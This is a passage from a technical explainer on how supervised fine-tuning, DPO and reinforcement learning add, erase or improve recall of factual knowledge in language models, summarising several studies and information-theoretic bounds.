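The model trained on unknown facts ended up failing 44% of the questions that the base model had always got right. Training on facts the model maybe knew worked best, raising accuracy on other maybe-known questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. The model got better at recalling facts it had already stored, without storing more. The format was the same throughout, so this improvement came from the choice of examples. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, but that fine-tuning teaches them more than style.

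They also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was unknown, accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were right at both points. At the best stopping point, it gave somewhat fewer right answers than the ordinary model (about 36% of all questions against 43%) and far fewer wrong ones (about 22% against 57%).

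The team tested only one model and studied only SFT. They suggest that DPO may also introduce new knowledge and that their findings could apply to it, but they left that for later work. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's developers used the results for Llama 3, choosing fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. SFT done this way adds few new facts because developers have tried to exclude them.

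### Facts and formats that work better

Gekhman's model eventually learned every unknown fact. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran a few thousand fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models to find out what makes this kind of learning easier. They began with the commonly cited contrast between learning a style and learning facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to write in ten tones, from formal to sycophantic, so well that another model matched its answers to the right tone 96.3% of the time. But when they fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024, after its training data ended, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. One question was about the heat index recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on April 28, 2024, which was 53 °C.

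The two tasks differ in several ways besides style and fact. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone contains about five bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of separate facts. The tone task also used conversations for both training and testing, while the Wikipedia task trained the model on articles and tested it with questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore invented facts about real and fictional people, species and companies, and varied one feature at a time. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format, and kept only test questions that the model always answered correctly when the prompt contained the information.

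The format of the training data mattered a great deal. Training on questions and answers worked best on almost every test, and articles were among the worst formats. Question-and-answer training beat article training even at filling in gaps in articles. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add knowledge by fine-tuning on company documents, but it is encouraging for DPO, in which the chosen answer usually follows a question. The question-and-answer format may also have helped Raghavendra and colleagues teach their model the news.

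Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Asked how many people had donated to a fictional legal campaign, one model wrote 912 instead of 578. Wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude but seldom close, as one would expect if the model had learned the kind of number but not its value. Zhao and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the difference between numbers and categories. Part of the reason may be that a three-digit number can take nearly ten bits to specify, while a category with a few plausible values takes two or three.

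Accuracy also fell, roughly as a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion. Models were poor at using a new fact as a step in reasoning, even when they could state it when asked directly. It made little difference whether the fact was about a real entity, a fictional one or a persona for the model to adopt. So learning a fact doesn't seem to be fundamentally different from learning a style. A few categorical facts in question-and-answer form are fairly easy to teach, while thousands of dates in long documents are hard.

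### The blind guess

A fine-tuned model will also meet questions about facts that it never learned at any stage. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what it answers then. They start from what the model can do during training when it has no stored link between a question and its answer. It can still lower its loss by finding the one set of answer probabilities that does best over all such examples:

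**P_unf = argmin_P Σ loss(P, sᵢ)**

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, and *sᵢ* is the training answer or the reward rule for example *i*. *P* does not depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a blind guess. In SFT, *P* is how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. For birthdays, the guess would be a date in the usual range. They hypothesize that the model gives the same guess when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

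"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" describes an experiment that fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second's, half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

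The same pattern appeared with short answers to trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions. It gave that answer about as often to questions it could have answered as to those it couldn't.

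Reinforcement learning also changed the blind guess. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO, an algorithm widely used for RLHF, and gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Under one rule, abstaining also scored −3, and under another it scored 0. A random guess among four letters earns on average

**0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75**

which is better than −3 and worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed at random, and the other abstained. The reward had changed what the model did when it lacked a fact without giving it the fact.

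A reward model can lack facts too, since it is a language model trained to score answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. If they were all wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. Even a reward model that has no information about Anya's birthday could therefore teach the language model whether to give a date.

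This had a large effect on longer texts. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, and another on texts written by Llama 2 7B, the model they built that reward model from. Llama's texts about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second reward model, which they call conservative, learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The share of true facts in the final models' texts was as follows.

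| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservatively trained model generated at least as many true facts as the model trained with SFT alone, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model's output was only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong about the short films.

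### Habit or interference

Blind guessing explains why a model gives wrong answers to questions it could never answer, but not why Gekhman's model began to fail on highly known facts. There are two main explanations for that failure. One is that the model forms a habit of giving answers that nothing in its weights supports, and does so even when it has stored the right answer. The other is interference, in which storing new facts changes weights that the old facts also depend on. If the problem is habit, the old facts are intact and a little further training should bring them back, whereas interference may have erased some of them.

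Gekhman and colleagues favor habit as the explanation, because the harm spread to seven relations that were not in the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are located made the model worse at naming a company's founder. The effect was weaker on these relations, with a loss of 0.3 points instead of 0.8 for each tenth of the training set. But interference could also explain this spread, if facts about places and founders share weights. The "I don't know" experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations either, since a model that learns to abstain learns neither the habit nor the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate facts the model had forgotten from facts it still encoded but failed to produce.

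*How do language models learn facts?* gives stronger evidence of interference. It trained a small model on biographies of fictional people. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data. It put too much probability on particular wrong answers, whereas a blind guess in Kang's sense would have given each answer a probability equal to its usual frequency. The results probably differ because Kang's models had trained on questions they could not answer, while the small model had trained only on people it was learning about.

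When the researchers fine-tuned this model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. They attribute this partly to the overconfidence, which training has to undo first. Mixing old biographies into the new data did not prevent the collapse but helped the model recover. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people did not cause a collapse.

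A language model has attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same behavior. The damage therefore seems to occur in the feed-forward layers, where new associations overwrite old ones.

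Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found an effect closer to habit. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university major and university. They used continued pretraining to teach the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them, and reserved 1,000 of those for testing. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. In each run, they replaced the people in one type of question with people the model had not been taught about.

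When the birth-year questions in training were about unknown people and the other questions were about known people, accuracy on known people's birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when every training question was about a known person. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points, and accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell from 19.9% to 17.9%.

The harm depended most on whether all the training facts for a type of question were unfamiliar. The same number of unknown birth years did much more harm when the training set contained no known ones. Interference from the new facts should have been about equal in both cases, so the extra harm seems to come from what the model learned about how to answer that type of question. However, the known examples also gave the model practice in recalling birth years, which may account for some of the difference.

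The best evidence that the old facts survived comes from a remedy that Dang and colleagues call KnownPatch. They fine-tuned the model on unknown facts of all four types and then finished with a small batch of known facts, 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, but it was clearly lower when the same examples were in random order. Even when the final batch left out one of the four types, accuracy on that type largely recovered. The test people appeared nowhere in fine-tuning, so the final batch could not have retaught their birth years, and the facts must have still been in the weights.

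Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift in attention. After training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. The errors also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Training on the original questions about unfamiliar people lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 points on variants that changed the meaning but few of the words, such as replacing "odd number" with "even number". Accuracy fell by only 6.7 points on paraphrases that kept the meaning and changed the words.

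This seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns in the small model. But the studies used very different models, and Dang's model also had to learn to answer questions, while the small one continued training on biographies. Attention to names also doesn't fully explain Dang's results. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values improved accuracy on the Wikidata questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

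### Names that resemble other names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 95%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, ending 11 or 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

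The next experiment used invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in every run, but name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by as much as 39 points when there were a million of them, while random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points. If the harm came from a general habit of giving answers without any basis, both kinds of place should have caused equal harm, because both required the model to give such answers.

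They also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. The similarity values in the table compare the base model's internal representations of the invented places with those of real cities, before any fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
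| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each place *x* has an internal representation *k_x*, and each possible answer *y* has a direction *u_y*. A matrix *W* links them, so that the score of answer *y* for place *x* is *u_yᵀ W k_x*. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds η(u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ to *W*, where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The same step changes the scores for Milan:

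**change in score of *y* for Milan = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩**

The last factor measures how much the representations of the two places overlap. If they are similar, learning about Bergadena also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. After enough pushes, Greece can overtake Italy. A random identifier overlaps with Milan much less, so the push is weak. Kaplan and colleagues present this as an idealization that predicts which facts will degrade more, but not by how much.

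This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A random identifier clearly marks a question as unusual, so the model could learn to guess only when a question contains one. The habit might also carry over more strongly between names that look alike, just as the errors in Dang's study spread between questions with similar wording. It is harder for habit to explain why the losses from name-like places kept rising up to a million examples, since a model should not need that many to learn to guess.

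The two explanations also overlap. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference may make a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it, which would fit the recovery under KnownPatch. Much of the damage would then be a drop in P(stated | stored) in the accuracy formula, as in the habit explanation. None of these experiments shows how much stored knowledge was lost.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

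Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the losses. One was to train only some of the weights. The other, self-distillation, trains all of them but adds a penalty:

**loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)**

The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of it saved after one epoch of training on known facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

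| Training on half known, half unknown facts | New facts learned | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | About 91% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. In the larger models, protecting the old facts required limiting training further, to one part of the attention layers. Self-distillation taught the new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Penalties on the weights did not achieve both, so keeping old facts seems to depend on preserving the model's predictions. However, the figures for new facts come from the training questions, so they do not show whether the model could answer reworded questions or reason with the facts.

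Kaplan and colleagues point out that RLHF uses a related penalty to keep a model close to its reference model. Their result suggests that such a penalty can protect old facts without preventing the model from learning new ones, if the training text states them.

They also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data, which is closer to ordinary post-training. These examples contain facts only incidentally, but accuracy on held-out facts still ended at 79.5%, below the base model's 82.0% and 7.4 points below the peak. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%, and a judge model rated the answers slightly higher.

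Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training set, as Llama 3's developers tried to do, can still make some facts the model already knows harder to recall. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16% to between 4% and 5%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set, it was about 14%.

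## What a reward can change when the model writes its own answers

SFT can teach a model an unfamiliar fact because the training text states it. In RLHF the model writes the answers itself, and training adds only a score for each one. These scores can make stored facts easier to recall. They can also teach the model a fact that no training text contained if it guesses the right answer, but for most facts guessing would take far too many tries.

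### One training step

Take the question "On what day of the year was Anya Briar Forger born?" and assume that nothing in the model's weights bears on the answer. To keep the example simple, let a checker give 1 point for October 2 and 0 for any other day. First, the model samples several answers, say eight. The checker scores them, a job that falls to the reward model in ordinary RLHF. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage *A*, which is how much better the answer scored than one would expect for that question. Finally, it updates the weights θ:

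**change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)**

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

An SFT update has the same form, except that *A* always equals 1 and *y* comes from a dataset. So if one of the eight answers is "October 2", the update moves the model toward that date much as an SFT example would, whether the model recalled the date or guessed it.

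The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to predict the score and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If none is right, all the scores are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about Anya from that step.

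PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) explains that both algorithms stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set fraction, which can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. If the limit were 20%, a day that started with a probability of 1 in 366 would need about 29 such increases to pass 50%. One lucky guess is therefore not enough, although each success makes the next one more likely. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little for facts, since PPO and GRPO did about equally well when Yang and colleagues trained models to recall facts.

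### The best model under a KL penalty

RLHF normally maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy from which training starts:

**E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)**

E[r] is the average reward over the model's own answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the same measure that Kaplan and colleagues used to preserve old facts during fine-tuning. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives the exact solution. The main step is to show that the expression above equals

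**β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)**, with **π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)**

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, and it does not depend on the model in training. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore π\*, which gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x).

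With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest and β = 0.1, the right answer's probability is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000, before rescaling. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.001 ends at

**(0.001 × 22,026) / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 0.96**

An answer that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁹ ends at only about 0.00002. The tipping point is a starting probability of about 1 in 22,000, or 14.4 bits. A day of the year takes 8.5 bits to specify, so it falls on the easy side of the tipping point, while Anya's full birth date takes about 16 bits and falls just on the hard side.

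Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π\* a "reward-tilted reference" and notes that it stays inside the reference model's support, the set of answers that model gives a nonzero probability. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so this limit excludes almost no answers. How much a reward can raise an unlikely answer's probability depends on β. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million, which brings the one-in-a-billion answer to 33%.

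### The model has to guess first

The formula for π\* describes the best model for someone who already has the reward of every possible answer. Training reveals rewards only for answers that the model writes. If the right answer has probability *p*, the chance that it turns up at least once in *n* samples is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table compares this limit with the one that the KL penalty sets.

| Starting probability | Example | Best model at β = 0.1 | Turns up in 8 samples | Turns up in 800 samples |
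|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 366 | Day of the year | 98% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Three-digit number | 96% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 1 in 67,200 | Full birth date | 25% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | Nine-digit number | 0.002% | Practically never | 0.00008% |

A reward can in principle teach a model a new fact. Suppose the model guesses uniformly among 366 days when asked for Anya's birthday, which is October 2. It will probably miss the date in one batch of eight samples, but it will probably find it over 100 passes through the data, with eight samples each time. If repeated rewards then make October 2 its usual answer, the weights encode about 8.5 bits that they lacked before. The model produced the date by chance, without any document or example answer stating it, and the checker supplied the information that it was right.

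The example makes two favorable assumptions, that the checker never errs and that the model spreads its guesses evenly. A real model may prefer a few dates and give others a probability well below 1 in 366. The 89% is also just the chance of finding the date at least once. The model must find it often enough to retain it, and Chang and colleagues showed that the gain from a single encounter partly fades as training continues on other text.

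Reinforcement learning also searches inefficiently. A person guessing a birthday would cross off each wrong date and need about 184 guesses on average. Under GRPO, a batch of wrong answers leads to no update, so the model may repeat wrong dates, and it needs 366 guesses on average.

Many facts are much harder to guess. A ten-digit phone number would take ten billion guesses on average, and the name of an obscure company's founder could be just as hard. Yang and colleagues' models rarely produced correct answers on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, and training by reward did little to improve their accuracy. Developers can get around this by adding a correct answer to the samples, but then the added text supplies the fact, as in SFT.

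How the checker assigns points can matter as much as the number of possible answers. Allen-Zhu and Li's 67,200 dates are combinations of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. If the checker scored only complete dates, a model guessing uniformly would need 67,200 samples on average to find the right one. If it scored month, day and year separately, a few hundred samples would usually be enough to find all three. Partial credit can therefore let a model learn some facts that it otherwise couldn't, but only if the answer has parts that the checker can score.

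### Where the information comes from

The date can enter only through the scores, so their source must have some information about it. Suppose a rater compares two equally plausible dates, one of them right, and picks the right one with probability *q*. The judgment then carries

**1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)**

bits about which date is right. A rater who is always right provides one bit. At 90% accuracy the figure falls to 0.53 bits, and at 75% to 0.19. A rater who chooses at random provides nothing, however many comparisons developers collect.

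The reward model can supply only facts it learned from the comparisons or from its own earlier training. If developers build it from the same base model as the assistant, its pretraining adds no new source of facts, although the reward model may be better at recognizing a right answer than the assistant is at producing one. A reward model built from a larger or more recent model might have facts that the assistant lacks. If a reward model gives every date the same score, exp(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels out, so their relative probabilities don't change.

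A score of right or wrong usually carries less than one bit of information. A wrong guess at Anya's birthday rules out only one of 366 days, which gives about 0.004 bits. A correct guess gives the full 8.5 bits but is rare. The average is about 0.027 bits per guess, so most of the computation goes into answers that provide almost no information.

### Bits per episode

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, turns this reasoning into a general limit. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. Schulman and his colleagues calculated that reinforcement learning supplies very little information, so they expected small matrices to be enough. When they used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the smallest matrices worked as well as training all the weights.

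An episode here is one sampled answer and its score. The update equals the advantage times a direction that depends only on the model and the answer it wrote. If *G* is the update and *R* the unknown rule that assigns rewards, then *R* can affect *G* only through the advantage. This gives

**I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B**

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward rule, given everything earlier in training. H(A) is the average information in the advantage, and *B* is the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit, regardless of answer length or model size. SFT can supply information with every token. For answers thousands of tokens long, Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than SFT.

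One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each. If each sample's reward provides at most one bit, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from them. The smallest LoRA matrices for the model had about 3 million parameters, and other research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, had 5.3 million training episodes, which would provide at most 5.3 million bits at the same rate.

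The bound applies directly to facts, because when answers are graded against a key, the reward rule contains the fact. It still leaves room for reinforcement learning to teach facts, since 320,000 bits would be enough for more than 37,000 birthdays at 8.5 bits each. But if the 10,000 problems had been unknown birthdays and the model had guessed 32 times for each, it would have found the right day for only about 840 of them. One SFT pass over the same people would have shown the model all 10,000 birthdays.

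Thinking Machines describes one bit per episode as an upper limit and notes that a model that never earns a reward learns nothing. The calculation covers only policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. Their LoRA experiments fit the theory but didn't measure how many bits a model absorbed or test unfamiliar facts. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a closer test, with 60 training runs in which models had to memorize a random number between 1 and *N*. In theory, supervised learning needs about the same number of episodes whatever the size of *N*, while learning from right-or-wrong rewards needs a number proportional to *N*. The post concludes that the theory held.

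Rewards can improve models quickly even if they carry little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative post, notes that strong gains can appear within ten training steps. It suggests that pretraining supplies many bits, most of them irrelevant to any particular task, while the few bits from a reward all concern success at that task. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the base model is only a few bits away from the desired behavior and fails when it is many bits away. This distinction fits factual questions well. A small change in how a model answers could help it recall thousands of stored facts, but learning thousands of random birthdays would take 8.5 bits for each one.

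### Teaching a model when to answer

Schulman, then at OpenAI, proposed a different use for rewards in a 2023 talk about truthfulness. He thought reinforcement learning was needed to teach a model when to express doubt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. On this view, SFT on an answer missing from the graph teaches the model to make things up. SFT can also teach phrases that express doubt but, in his view, not when to use them.

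Teaching a model when to abstain is a more realistic task for a reward than supplying the missing facts. One rule about abstaining can apply to any number of questions, so it may take little information to teach. Schulman still saw difficulties with this approach. OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which show which answer is better but not by how much, and raters often lacked the information to check a statement. He said human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

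Yoav Goldberg extended this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Developers cannot write SFT answers that match a model's knowledge because they do not know which facts it has. With reinforcement learning they don't need to, because made-up answers will usually be wrong and score badly over time. Goldberg suggested high scores for right answers, somewhat low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that the balance is hard to get right.

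Such a reward would also discourage the guessing that could lead a model to a new fact. The rule that led Kang and colleagues' model to abstain gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that rule, a random guess at Anya's birthday would score about −2.99 on average, and a model that stops guessing for this reason will not find the correct date, October 2. If the rule instead gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a wrong guess would score the same as abstaining. The model could then learn the date, but the reward would also encourage it to keep making up answers.

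One reader of Goldberg's post objected that Schulman's argument treats the graph as fixed, though fine-tuning all of a model's weights can change it. Gekhman and colleagues' later results support this objection, since their model eventually learned every unknown fact in its training data. Reinforcement learning can change the same weights, so it can change the graph too. Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored, models trained with RLHF hallucinated more than those trained with SFT alone. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

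### How far stored knowledge can move

Another argument that preference optimization leaves stored facts mostly unchanged is based on the KL penalty. Yamamoto and Kawahara, who use continued pretraining to store facts and then DPO to make them easier to retrieve, make this argument in two steps.

The first step limits how far the best model can be from the reference model. Because π\* maximizes reward minus penalty, it must do at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. It follows that

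**KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δr / β**

where Δr is the increase in average reward. DPO has the same ideal solution, so the limit applies to it too. In the birthday example, the average reward rises from about 0.003 to 0.98, which at β = 0.1 allows a divergence of up to 9.8. The actual divergence of π\* is about 5.7.

The second step connects this distance to storage. Let S(θ) be the share of facts that the weights store. Yamamoto and Kawahara assume that S depends on the weights only through the probabilities the model gives to its answers. They also assume that it changes by at most *L* times the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then yields

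**|S(θ) − S(θ_ref)| ≤ L · √(KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) / 2)**

This limits both gains and losses of stored facts, but the limit is useful only when the divergence is small. If *L* were 1, a divergence of 0.02 would allow storage to change by at most 10 percentage points. The birthday example has a divergence of 5.7, so its limit would be about 170 percentage points. No share can change by more than 100, so the bound does not rule out learning the date. Nobody has measured *L*, so the actual limit could be looser or tighter.

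The assumption that what a model stores depends only on its answer probabilities is also doubtful. Gekhman and colleagues found with the Volvo bus that a model's weights can encode more than its answer probabilities show, so two models with identical answers could store different facts. The assumption also makes storage hard to distinguish from accessibility, although the argument is supposed to separate the two.

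The first limit applies to π\*, not to the model that training actually produces, so it doesn't constrain a model trained for too long. Depending on the learning rate and the number of steps, that model can move well past π\*. The second inequality still holds for it, but the larger divergence makes the limit weaker. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's tests on questions about long stories, accuracy with both standard DPO and their own variant ended about 6 points below its peak. Halving the learning rate reduced the drop to between 1 and 1.5 points. Lost knowledge may not explain all of the 6-point drop, since standard DPO also produced many answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

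Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and recent versions of Kimi, two Chinese model families, among the systems trained without it. With β = 0, the term Δr/β sets no limit, but the model may still stay fairly close to where it started. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those nearest the original model. This tendency may protect facts unrelated to the task. It need not stop the model from learning Anya's birthday, because even the nearest model that always answers "October 2" has a divergence of 5.9 from the original on that question.

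## Reinforcement learning that improves recall of known facts

Rewards are a slow way to teach a model Anya's birthday because nothing in its weights favors October 2. Recall of a stored fact is easier to improve because the right answer may already have a probability of a few percent, so the model will sometimes write it and a reward can reinforce it. Training on many such questions might also improve recall of facts that the training questions don't cover. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues tested whether it does.

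### Rewards for short answers

Yang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 that already had ordinary post-training. These open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a single entity, such as a person or place, without any reasoning. The model wrote five answers to each training question on each of eight passes, for a total of 40 per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the answers with the answer key. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and all others 0, and GRPO used these rewards to update the weights.

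The questions came from four benchmarks. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and PopQA contains template questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. SimpleQA is by far the hardest. To test only facts that training had not supplied, the team compared each test question with the most similar training questions and removed it if one of them covered the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

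| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.54% | 30.15% | 23.52% | 5.43% |
| SFT | 62.35% | 29.45% | 29.52% | 5.43% |
| DPO | 64.40% | 30.48% | 24.49% | 5.11% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.21% | 36.70% | 27.75% | 5.52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.89% | 46.39% | 31.44% | 4.74% |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model also writes its own answers, but training uses only the correct ones, as in SFT.

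Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by 16 points, while SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged. OLMo gained 14 points and Qwen 13. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, so larger models benefit too. SFT quickly taught the models the answers to the training questions, but this hardly helped with other questions. Choosing the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model also improved accuracy little, because if a model usually gets a question wrong, its most common answer is probably wrong too.

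Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, except SimpleQA. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, saw much less transfer when they used the same method as a baseline. They trained on questions that require several linked facts, and every prompt included some retrieved facts but never the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions and from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA. A model that trains with helpful facts in its prompt may learn to use those facts and get little practice at recall, so the transfer seems to depend on how the training questions are presented.

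### How rare answers became usual ones

Yang and colleagues took the test questions that a model got wrong under greedy decoding before training, and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 sampled answers. They then checked how many of these questions the model answered correctly after training. Training corrected about 52% of the errors when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. The questions in the second group needed only a small change, since the model already gave the right answer in more than half of its samples.

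Training corrected 6–13% of the errors on Natural Questions even when the right answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had stored these facts but gave them very low probabilities.

They also compared pass@k before and after training. With one or two samples, a trained model found as many right answers as the untrained model did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed with more samples and nearly closed at 256, as one would expect if training raised P(stated | stored) and left P(stored) about the same.

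The third analysis asked which training questions had produced the improvement. The researchers sorted them by the same count of right answers in 128 samples and trained separate models on groups of equal size. They expressed each result as a share of the gain from the full training set:

**share recovered = (accuracy with subset − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all data − accuracy before)**

| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
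|---|---|
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| None | 83% |
| None, or 3 to 64 | 100% |

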